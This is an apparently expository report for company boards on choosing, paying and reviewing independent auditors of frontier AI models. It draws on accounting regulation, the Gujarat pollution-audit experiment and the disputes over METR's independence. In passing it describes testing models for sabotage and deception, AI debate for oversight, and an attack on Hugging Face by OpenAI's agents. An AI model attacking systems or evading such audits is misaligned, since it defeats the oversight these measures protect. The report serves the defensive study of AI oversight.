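If one expert is a much better speaker, a written exchange removes some of that advantage. The board can set a word limit, require a source for every factual claim and have its technical adviser check the sources before the directors read the exchange. The board should also let directors say what they did not understand. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a format in which judges were sometimes confused about basic points and nobody cleared up the confusion. Debates in that format often ended too early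 because the honest side overestimated how strong its argument was.

### A selection panel

A panel of three to five people can read the evidence and recommend a candidate to the board. It might include a director, the technical adviser and someone who has managed audits in another industry. Managers who will have to answer to the auditor can give the panel information, but they should not vote.

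Panel members should vote in writing before they discuss the candidates. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Members were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after. The researchers calculated that if the groups had voted, with more weight for confident members, the votes would have been right 65% of the time. That is only slightly better, so the main reason to vote first is that discussion did not help.

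Pressure to agree can make a panel less accurate. When the researchers made panels of three identical AI models reach a consensus, members in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, and members of the majority only 5% of the time. The panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. People may behave differently, but most directors have probably seen a colleague agree just to end a meeting.

Discussion is still useful for sharing facts. One member may have noticed that a candidate's lead tester is leaving in March. The panel can vote again after learning something like that, but the chair should record both votes and what changed between them.

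### Putting an expert on the board

A board could instead recruit a director who understands AI audits. The closest evidence comes from audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees* (DeFond, Hann and Hu, 2005) studied 702 outside directors who joined such committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts, took effect. It measured how far each company's share price moved beyond its expected change over the three days around the announcement.

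Share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts to their audit committees. They did not react to appointees with other financial expertise, whom the law also came to count as financial experts. The rise was concentrated in companies that were already fairly well governed, perhaps because an expert can do little if the board doesn't listen. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, a smaller study of 136 announcements, also found that prices rose when new members had financial expertise.

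Both studies measured what investors expected, which could have been wrong, and neither measured whether the experts caught more errors. Companies also choose when to appoint an expert, so investors may have been reacting to other signs that a company was improving. Still, the difference between accountants and other financial experts is a good reason to define the expertise narrowly, since a director who once ran a software company may know nothing about testing a model for deception.

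Few boards have directors with AI expertise. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports that 51% of S&P 500 companies disclose technology skills among their directors. Business Chief (2026) cites The Conference Board's finding that 2.7% of directors have disclosed AI expertise. Hawkins (2026), in *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*, cites a report that 13% of companies have at least one director with AI-related expertise. AI developers' boards may have more of this expertise, but someone who knows how to build models does not necessarily know how to audit them.

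Recruitment habits will probably keep these numbers low. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of American public companies, 81% called fit with the board's culture very important in their next recruit, but only 27% said the same of specialised expertise. The Conference Board's *Fewer Fresh Faces are Entering Corporate Boardrooms* (2026) adds that first-time directors make up a shrinking share of appointments. This probably works against people who have tested frontier models, many of whom have presumably never sat on a company board.

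Unlike an adviser, an expert director can question the auditor all year and vote on what to do about its findings. But the other directors may stop forming their own opinions. If nine directors follow the expert, a ten-to-nothing vote reflects only one person's judgment. The board should therefore still pay for outside advice, and the expert director should speak last. Hiring an adviser is also much quicker than recruiting a director, which matters for a December deadline.

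### When the advisers still disagree

Suppose adviser A recommends a bidder that uses AI agents to read test conversations, and adviser B objects, each for several reasons. The chair can ask both to complete the sentence "I would change my mind if…" and compare their answers. The advisers may agree that the agents are fast and cheap, and disagree only about whether the agents would notice rare signs of sabotage, which is a factual question the board can test.

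A specialist could hide five conversations that show sabotage among 2,000 ordinary ones and give the bidder a day to find them. Before the test, each adviser should write down how many they expect the bidder to find, and the board should write down what it will do for each possible result. If adviser A predicted at least four, adviser B predicted at most one and the bidder finds five, the board can hire the bidder. If the bidder finds three, neither adviser was right, and the board might hire it on condition that people read more of the conversations. The test is worth paying for only if some result would change the board's decision.

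Working through a disagreement in this way may suit non-experts better than watching a debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared the two using AI advisers and AI judges. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the advisers resolved their disagreement step by step, while stronger judges did slightly worse. The comparison used only one pair of advisers, and people might respond differently. Advisers who work together can also talk each other into a mistake, so the board should get a separate written answer from each before they start.

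Sometimes the advisers agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. One thinks another round of tests is worth a month's delay, and the other doesn't. That decision belongs to the directors, and they don't need technical training to make it.

Other disagreements are factual but impossible to test in time, such as whether a model will behave the same way a year from now. The board can compare what would happen if each adviser were wrong. Following the more cautious adviser may waste $200,000 on extra tests that find nothing, while following the other may lead the board to release a dangerous model that nobody examined properly. Unless the extra tests are very expensive or very unlikely to find anything, the board should buy them and ask the auditor to describe the unresolved question in its report.

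## Securing independence: ties, appointment and pay

Tests, past forecasts and advisers' opinions are mostly evidence of an auditor's competence. They are much weaker evidence of whether it would report a fault when doing so could mean losing money or future work. But a board can find out what each candidate would lose by reporting bad news, then arrange the appointment and pay to reduce that loss.

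### Ties a director can check

Shares are the easiest tie to put a price on. Suppose a lead auditor owns $2 million of the developer's shares and finds a fault that would delay a release and lower the share price by 5%. Reporting it would cost the auditor $100,000. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They stop short of a complete ban because many experts in frontier AI own such shares, and former employees of a private company often can't sell theirs quickly.

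Relying on one client's fees can also threaten an auditor's independence. Other industries often see a threat once a client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI evaluator would struggle to stay below either figure. If it audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees and had no other clients, each would supply almost 17%. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, although an evaluator could also take on other kinds of client.

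A low percentage can be misleading too. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so it would easily have passed a 10% test. But the fees mattered far more to the partners who handled Enron's account. A board should therefore ask how much the lead auditor's own pay and promotion depend on keeping the client. The consulting was also a problem because Andersen ended up auditing work it had helped design.

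Disclosures can easily miss an evaluator's past and future jobs. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum standard, covers only current ones. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal PNAS, which asks authors about the previous 48 months. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. Another METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. METR disclosed the talks in its report, but the answer to the checklist's question about employment was still "No".

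Making former employees wait a few years before auditing their old company would weaken such ties, but it would also exclude some of the people who know its systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do a narrow technical job on the audit without leading it. The board should then make sure the lead auditor directs the work and doesn't just sign a report that someone with a conflict of interest wrote.

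A tie to a competitor can matter as much as one to the developer, since a rival may gain from a harsh report. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, if Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

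A board can put the questions below to everyone on the proposed team, and to the managers who decide their pay.

| Tie | What to ask | A reasonable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | Do you, your partner or your dependants own shares or options in the developer or a competitor? | The lead auditor owns none, and others sell or disclose theirs |
| Fees | What share of the firm's income, and of your own bonus, would come from this client? | The board sets a limit before it sees the bids |
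| Other work | What has the firm sold the developer in the past five years, and what is it trying to sell now? | The firm sells it nothing else during the audit |
| Jobs | Have you worked for the developer in the past four years, or discussed a job there? | A narrow role for former staff, and withdrawal once job talks begin |
| Family and close friends | Does anyone close to you work for the developer or sit on its board? | Somebody else decides what the report says about that person's work |
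| Beliefs | What have you said in public about this company and about AI risk? | The board adds a reviewer with different views |

People can lie in their answers, so the board should get them in writing and make a false answer grounds for dismissal.

### The dispute over METR

Several of these ties came up in September 2026, when critics questioned METR's independence soon after it helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too close to the leading developers. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

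That reply addresses the finished investigation but not future ones. The OpenAI Foundation also appointed Christiano to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. If the same investigator examined OpenAI again, they would be reviewing work for which their spouse was partly responsible. A board with a similar case should ask both when talks about the appointment began and when it took effect.

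Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly that METR is not. Part of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

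The two sides also disagree about money. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models for free. Gyges thinks these tokens are worth millions of dollars. Free use of a model to test it seems more like access than payment. However, METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and would otherwise have to buy them, so a developer could hurt METR by withdrawing them without breaking any promise about funding.

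Gyges traces some of METR's money back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic, and it funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Gyges says METR has mostly cut that tie, but it received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. It is also unclear what such donors would want, since as investors they might prefer a gentle report on Anthropic, but as funders of AI safety research they presumably want the dangers found. A board should ask what share of the auditor's budget each donor provides and whether the donor could stop paying because of a finding.

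METR isn't unusual in this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds many shared funders among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and staff who have moved between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman judges these ties by a test from METR's own conflicts policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities with money from oil investors paid for the evaluators. A director can use this test without knowing anything about AI.

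Other critics objected to METR's beliefs. Many evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) also complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. An opinion on immigration seems unlikely to affect whether someone reports a broken safeguard. A belief that AI will probably cause a catastrophe is more relevant, since it could lead an auditor to treat weak evidence as a serious danger. The board can check for this with the clean cases in a known-answer test. The same belief could also make an auditor more lenient with a developer that shares it, which a test with no real client won't reveal.

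AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points seem right. Brundage and colleagues put the number of people in dedicated evaluation organisations at a few hundred in January 2026. The field's size explains why evaluators have so many ties, but ties that are hard to avoid can still do harm. METR has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to its industry contacts, including the scale of the Hugging Face attack. That is some evidence that it hasn't kept quiet because of its ties, although nobody outside METR knows what it might have left out.

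A board that wants METR's knowledge can set conditions when hiring it. The board can choose METR staff with few ties to the developer, have a firm from another profession audit the records and controls, and let that firm see METR's draft findings before management does.

### Evaluators inside the company

The critics had a particular reason to look at METR that month, because on 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and named METR as an example. He compared this to banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic promised to go first, whatever other developers did.

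Anthropic's METR team had started by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided six people with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, but that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, so a director should ask how much of that business depends on good relations with Anthropic.

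The best argument for embedding is that it makes evaluators more competent. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions as people make them and talk to employees, while an outsider who gets three weeks with a finished model can't do any of these things.

The main objection is that the evaluators will be absorbed into the company they evaluate. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy Friday night drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges adds that the comparison with banks fails, because a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't end the supervision.

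Both sides could be right, since embedding an auditor may raise its competence and lower its independence. Suppose an outside auditor has competence of 0.4 and independence of 0.8. Across 100 developers with one material fault each, it would report 32 faults. If embedding raised its competence to 0.8 and lowered its independence to 0.6, it would report 48. Embedding would reduce the number reported only if independence fell below 0.4. These numbers are invented, and independence could fall most for faults that would embarrass people the auditor has befriended at the developer.

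METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what deep access can produce. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers at least know what they are missing, but they have to take more on trust than with a test that others can repeat.

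A board that accepts embedded evaluators can limit how much they become part of the company by replacing some of them every six months or so. At least one person who has never worked inside the company should also review the evidence and sign the report.

### When disclosure backfires

Much of the current system for managing conflicts consists of telling people about them. Experiments suggest that this can make biased advice worse.

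In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator got advice from someone who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The estimators learned about the second group's conflict of interest in only some cases.

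| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less. Their estimates were about $6 below it, compared with about $3 when they didn't know. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, more than enough to offset the extra caution, so estimates were higher with disclosure than without it.

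The researchers suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel morally free to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found support for both explanations. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy.

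Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), some researchers think that feedback, penalties and social norms prevent the harm outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, their main concern, doctors often don't realise they are biased. AI auditors are probably more like these doctors, since an evaluator who likes a company's staff may sincerely find their explanations convincing.

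An auditor's report is also harder to adjust than advice about a jar, because an estimator can subtract $6 but a director who learns that the lead auditor owns shares has no similar way to correct "we found no material fault". The director can only replace the auditor or get someone else to check the work. Disclosure is still useful because it lets the board do one of these, and an auditor who has to publish its ties may avoid having some of those ties. The board should decide how it will respond to each kind of tie before it reads the disclosures. Otherwise, it may feel reassured by the auditor's honesty and do nothing.

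### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what a board or regulator could change comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many plants there must have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and traditionally the plant chose and paid the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to the new system and leaving 240 under the old one.

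The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements.
- A separate technical team made back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

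The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The researchers had changed only the rules for auditors, so plants apparently cut emissions because they expected accurate reports to reach the regulator.

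Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully where the new rules applied and kept reporting falsely elsewhere, so the old system's false reports weren't mainly due to incompetent or unusually dishonest people. An auditor's independence could vary from plant to plant, depending on who had appointed them and who might check their work.

Nobody can tell which of the four changes did the most good, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Random assignment may have been enough, since a plant couldn't threaten to hire somebody else. Or auditors may have told the truth only because they feared a back-check, in which case central payment without back-checks would do little. Comparing the two years can't isolate the accuracy bonus either, because by the second year auditors had also learned how back-checks worked. Separating the effects would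 have required several groups of plants, each with a different combination of changes. A developer that copies one part of the system therefore has no reason to expect the full 80% improvement.

Some AI audit findings are harder to back-check than chimney emissions, which a second team can measure again and compare with the first reading. Some AI tests are just as easy to repeat, but if two teams disagree about whether a model is deceiving people, the board may not know which is right. Back-checks will work best on release records, security tests and other findings that somebody else can reproduce.

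### Competition among vehicle testers

Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants that hired them. Competition can make this problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they had failed.

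Cleaner cars in areas with many testing stations could explain some of the difference in pass rates, but not why customers whose cars failed were more likely to leave when they had more alternatives. This suggests that testers faced pressure to be lenient, even though leniency was illegal.

Bennett and colleagues think the pressure is strongest where testers can't compete on price. AI auditors can set their own prices, but price may hardly matter to a developer with billions in revenue. If one auditor charges $600,000 and another $1 million, the difference is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major release. Auditors might then compete by asking for less access or writing milder reports.

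Competition doesn't always have this effect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The results probably differ because the clients want different things. Someone guessing the value of the coins in a jar wants the truth, so an honest adviser attracts more business, while someone with an old car wants it to pass. Managers who have promised investors a release in March may be more like the car owner, even if the directors want the truth.

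If developers choose their own auditors, a larger pool gives them more chances to find a lenient one. This is a problem for the common proposal to increase the number of AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues reasonably want a large and varied pool because it would provide more skills and encourage better methods.

### Who could choose and pay for AI auditors

**The developer chooses and pays.** The strongest argument for this arrangement is that the developer may know better than anyone who is competent. Its engineers have read several evaluators' reports and know which ones found something new. The developer can also hire quickly, and may share more with people it trusts. But it could use the same knowledge to choose the auditor most likely to miss its faults. The board can still draw on the engineers' knowledge by asking them to rank the candidates' technical work, with reasons, and leaving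 the choice to others.

An auditor still depends on the developer even when it takes no fee. Developers don't pay METR, but they decide whether it gets access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this can pressure evaluators to soften their findings.

**A committee of directors chooses the auditor, and the company pays.** Since the Enron scandal, American law has made the audit committees of listed companies responsible for choosing their financial auditors. Directors can see confidential information, owe duties to the company rather than its managers, and can begin without anyone's permission. But they often own shares and may want a model released as much as management does. Brundage and colleagues note that accountants still depended on their clients after the law changed. The committee may also add little independence if it chooses from management's list of three candidates.

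**A clearinghouse assigns auditors.** In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal body that would do this. Developers that joined would pay into a common fund. No auditor could win work by being lenient, and small evaluators wouldn't need contacts at a big developer to get started. This option is closest to the Gujarat experiment, but a developer's board should not assume that it would include back-checks.

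The fee would be optional, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. Political interference is also possible. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but a less independent agency could send a friendly auditor to a company the government likes. Drawing auditors' names in public would help, but each draw would have to be limited to auditors with the right specialty, since random assignment could otherwise send biologists to test network security. In specialties with only one or two qualified auditors, the draw would make little difference.

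**Insurers choose.** An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an auditor who finds faults. It also insures many companies and could compare auditors' reports with later claims. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider insurers natural clients for auditors. But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. If a policy covers at most $500 million, an accident that causes $50 billion in damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $500 million. Insurers may therefore choose auditors well for ordinary failures but poorly for catastrophes. They could also exclude AI risks from their policies and lose interest in audits.

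**The state pays.** A public body can choose auditors on behalf of people who have no contract with the developer, and the law can require the developer to give those auditors access. The public body could employ its own staff, as the UK AI Security Institute does, or hire private auditors with money from a levy on the industry. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, enough for about ten level 2 audits at the minimum price that Brundage and colleagues estimated. However, a government that buys a company's models for its army, or wants to stay ahead of another country, may not welcome a report that halts a release. A small agency may also know too little to choose auditors well.

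Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model because so little evidence compares them. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason not to let managers choose or pay their auditors, but it can't show whether directors, insurers or a public body would do better. A mixed model may soon be possible, in which an independent committee could draw one of two well-tested candidates by lot while an insurer or agency pays for back-checks.

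### What a board can do alone

A board facing the 31 December deadline can still appoint the auditor through independent directors, even if the full oversight committee doesn't meet until January. These directors should not have worked for the company in recent years, and their pay should not depend on the next release. They should write the shortlist themselves and take management's comments in writing. If two candidates seem equally good, drawing lots removes the suspicion that one was chosen for promising to be lenient.

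The directors should set the auditor's fee and term before the work begins. They can put the fee in an account that management does not control and release it as the auditor delivers each report, whatever the report concludes. The same account can hold the reserve for unexpected leads.

A single term of about three years, with no renewal, would remove much of the auditor's incentive to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year in profit from a client and hopes to keep the work for another four years. If a harsh but honest report lowers its chance of keeping the work by 50 percentage points, that report costs it $600,000 on average. With a fixed term, the auditor has no renewal to lose, though it may still worry about frightening other developers. A much shorter term would waste knowledge, because a new auditor needs months to learn how the company works.

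The contract should guarantee the auditor free tokens and access to models and staff for the whole term. It should also bar the auditor from selling the company anything else, and the company from hiring anyone on the audit team, until a year after the term ends.

A fixed term gives the auditor little protection if management can end it early. Only the independent directors should be able to dismiss the auditor, and the contract should list the grounds, such as a false answer about ties or a failed known-answer test. The company should have to announce any dismissal or resignation within days. American listed companies that change accountants must already report the change within four business days and ask the outgoing firm to state publicly whether it agrees with their explanation. An AI developer can put the same duty in its auditor's contract and permit the auditor to speak to any firm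 the developer invites to replace it.

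## Reviewing the auditor's work: peers and inspectors

A contract can protect an auditor from management, but the board still needs someone who understands audits to check whether the auditor did its job. In peer review, members of the same profession check the work, as when one AI evaluator reads another's files. In inspection, a public or publicly mandated body checks it and can punish the auditor for bad work. Peer reviewers and inspectors read the auditor's own records, whereas someone doing a back-check examines the developer again. Reading the records usually costs less and also covers judgments that can't be checked by repeating a measurement.

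### What a reviewer does with an audit file

An audit file contains the plan, test logs, interview notes, drafts and the reasons for each conclusion. Suppose an AI auditor reported no evidence that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. A reviewer would start from the report and work backwards:

1. Pick the conclusions that would do the most harm if they were wrong, and a few others at random so that the auditor can't guess which ones.
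2. Find the evidence behind each. For the cyberattack claim, that means the test logs, the version of the model and the number of attempts.
3. Decide whether the evidence was enough. Twenty attempts with the safeguards still on would not be.
4. Look for anything that points the other way, such as a run in which the model nearly got in, or a finding that is in the second draft and missing from the final report.
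5. Ask the testers, separately, what they found and what they had no time to try.
6. Send the auditor written criticisms, read its replies and decide which criticisms stand.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, works in much the same way. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the PCAOB picks most audits because they look risky and some at random. Within each audit, it concentrates on the parts that matter most. In 2025, for example, it looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed.

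A file review relies on a file the auditor wrote, which is an obvious weakness. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, note that peer reviewers in accounting did not directly test whether the work was right, so a firm could hide problems by tidying its paperwork and coaching its staff. PCAOB inspectors also announce their visits. An auditor who noticed a fault and never wrote it down may have a spotless file. AI auditors' files could be better evidence, because computers can log every test automatically. The board's contract should require the auditor to keep those logs from the first day and show them to a reviewer.

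### Peer review among American accountants

For nearly 25 years, American audit firms policed themselves through peer review. Every three years, each firm was reviewed, usually by another firm, and it could choose its reviewer. Critics summed up the system as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours." In December 2001, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about Enron.

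Hilary and Lennox tested whether clients valued the reviewers' opinions. They collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many listed clients each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its review.

| Reviewer's opinion | Firms | Average change in number of clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% |
| Significant weaknesses, none serious | 507 | −0.3% |
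| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

The opinions had no significant link with firms' gains and losses of clients in the year before the review, which suggests that clients were not just leaving firms they already knew were bad. Clients also responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have audited accounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had acted against as misleading. So the opinions contained real information, although nobody knows how many weaknesses the reviewers missed.

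Reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with, such as those with offices within 50 miles of their own. This was probably because reviewers with no competing business were too gentle, rather than because rivals exaggerated. Reviewed firms could dispute an unfair review in a letter, but Hilary and Lennox read all the letters and found none that did.

Letting audit firms choose their own reviewers also did damage. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, looked at 907 cases in which a firm had two reviews in a row. Of the 26 firms whose first review reported serious weaknesses, 18 (69%) changed reviewer, compared with 32% of the other firms. A board that wants an AI auditor's work reviewed should therefore pick the reviewer itself.

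### What changed when inspectors took over

After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who cannot work for audit firms, and gets its money from fees on listed companies. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

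LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (2016) describes a common view that this change traded expertise for independence. The inspectors were experienced (the PCAOB said in 2004 that they averaged 12 years in public practice), but they no longer did audits themselves.

Clients seem to have learned less from the inspectors than from the peer reviewers. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports issued up to the end of 2007 and found no significant link between the faults reported at a firm and the clients it later gained or lost. They blame the way the PCAOB reports its findings. Peer reviewers gave an overall verdict and described weaknesses in the firm's quality control. The PCAOB gives no overall verdict, and by law it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months.

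The PCAOB's reports list the serious faults found in each audit, but simply counting them can be misleading. Firms with at least 100 listed clients averaged 10.5 faults per report, while firms with one client averaged about 0.5, largely because the inspectors had examined far more of the big firms' audits.

Lennox and Pittman cite a 2007 study by Gunny and Zhang that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Gunny and Zhang compared both kinds of report with the quality of the clients' published earnings. PCAOB reports of accounting violations were associated with poorer earnings quality, but unfavourable peer reviews were not. Hilary and Lennox instead mostly measured whether clients acted on a review, and clients can ignore a correct report or act on a poor one.

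An inspector may also improve audits without telling clients anything useful. Researchers can't easily test this within the United States, because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits listed companies there. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments barred it from doing so. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation. This was true whether or not the auditor's country had its own audit regulator. Countries that keep foreign inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect audits, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

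Two later studies support the idea that actual visits matter. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' work for clients not listed in the US, across 55 countries. Those audits also improved after a PCAOB visit, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) concludes that inspections prompted auditors to correct deficiencies in their audits of companies' internal controls.

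Boards would probably be best served by reviews that combine an inspector's independence with a peer reviewer's plain verdict. Reviews should also be published quickly. The PCAOB took an average of 8.5 months to publish a report after finishing an inspection, and an AI developer may have replaced its main model by then.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

On 13 August 2026, the PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion.

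| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB (2026) points out that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. These rates also do not describe all of a firm's audits, because the inspectors look for risky ones. The PCAOB reported a higher rate, 39%, for all the firms it inspected in 2024, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports 66% for audits of brokers in 2025.

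The combined rate for the four biggest firms fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that better audits explain the whole drop. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce a drop this large about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%.

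Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. One law firm told auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work at EY, and Kramer could not establish whether he stayed out of decisions about EY. The PCAOB also published no study of the improvement, though it had published one the year before. Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential. A change in which audits the inspectors chose to review could also have lowered the rate.

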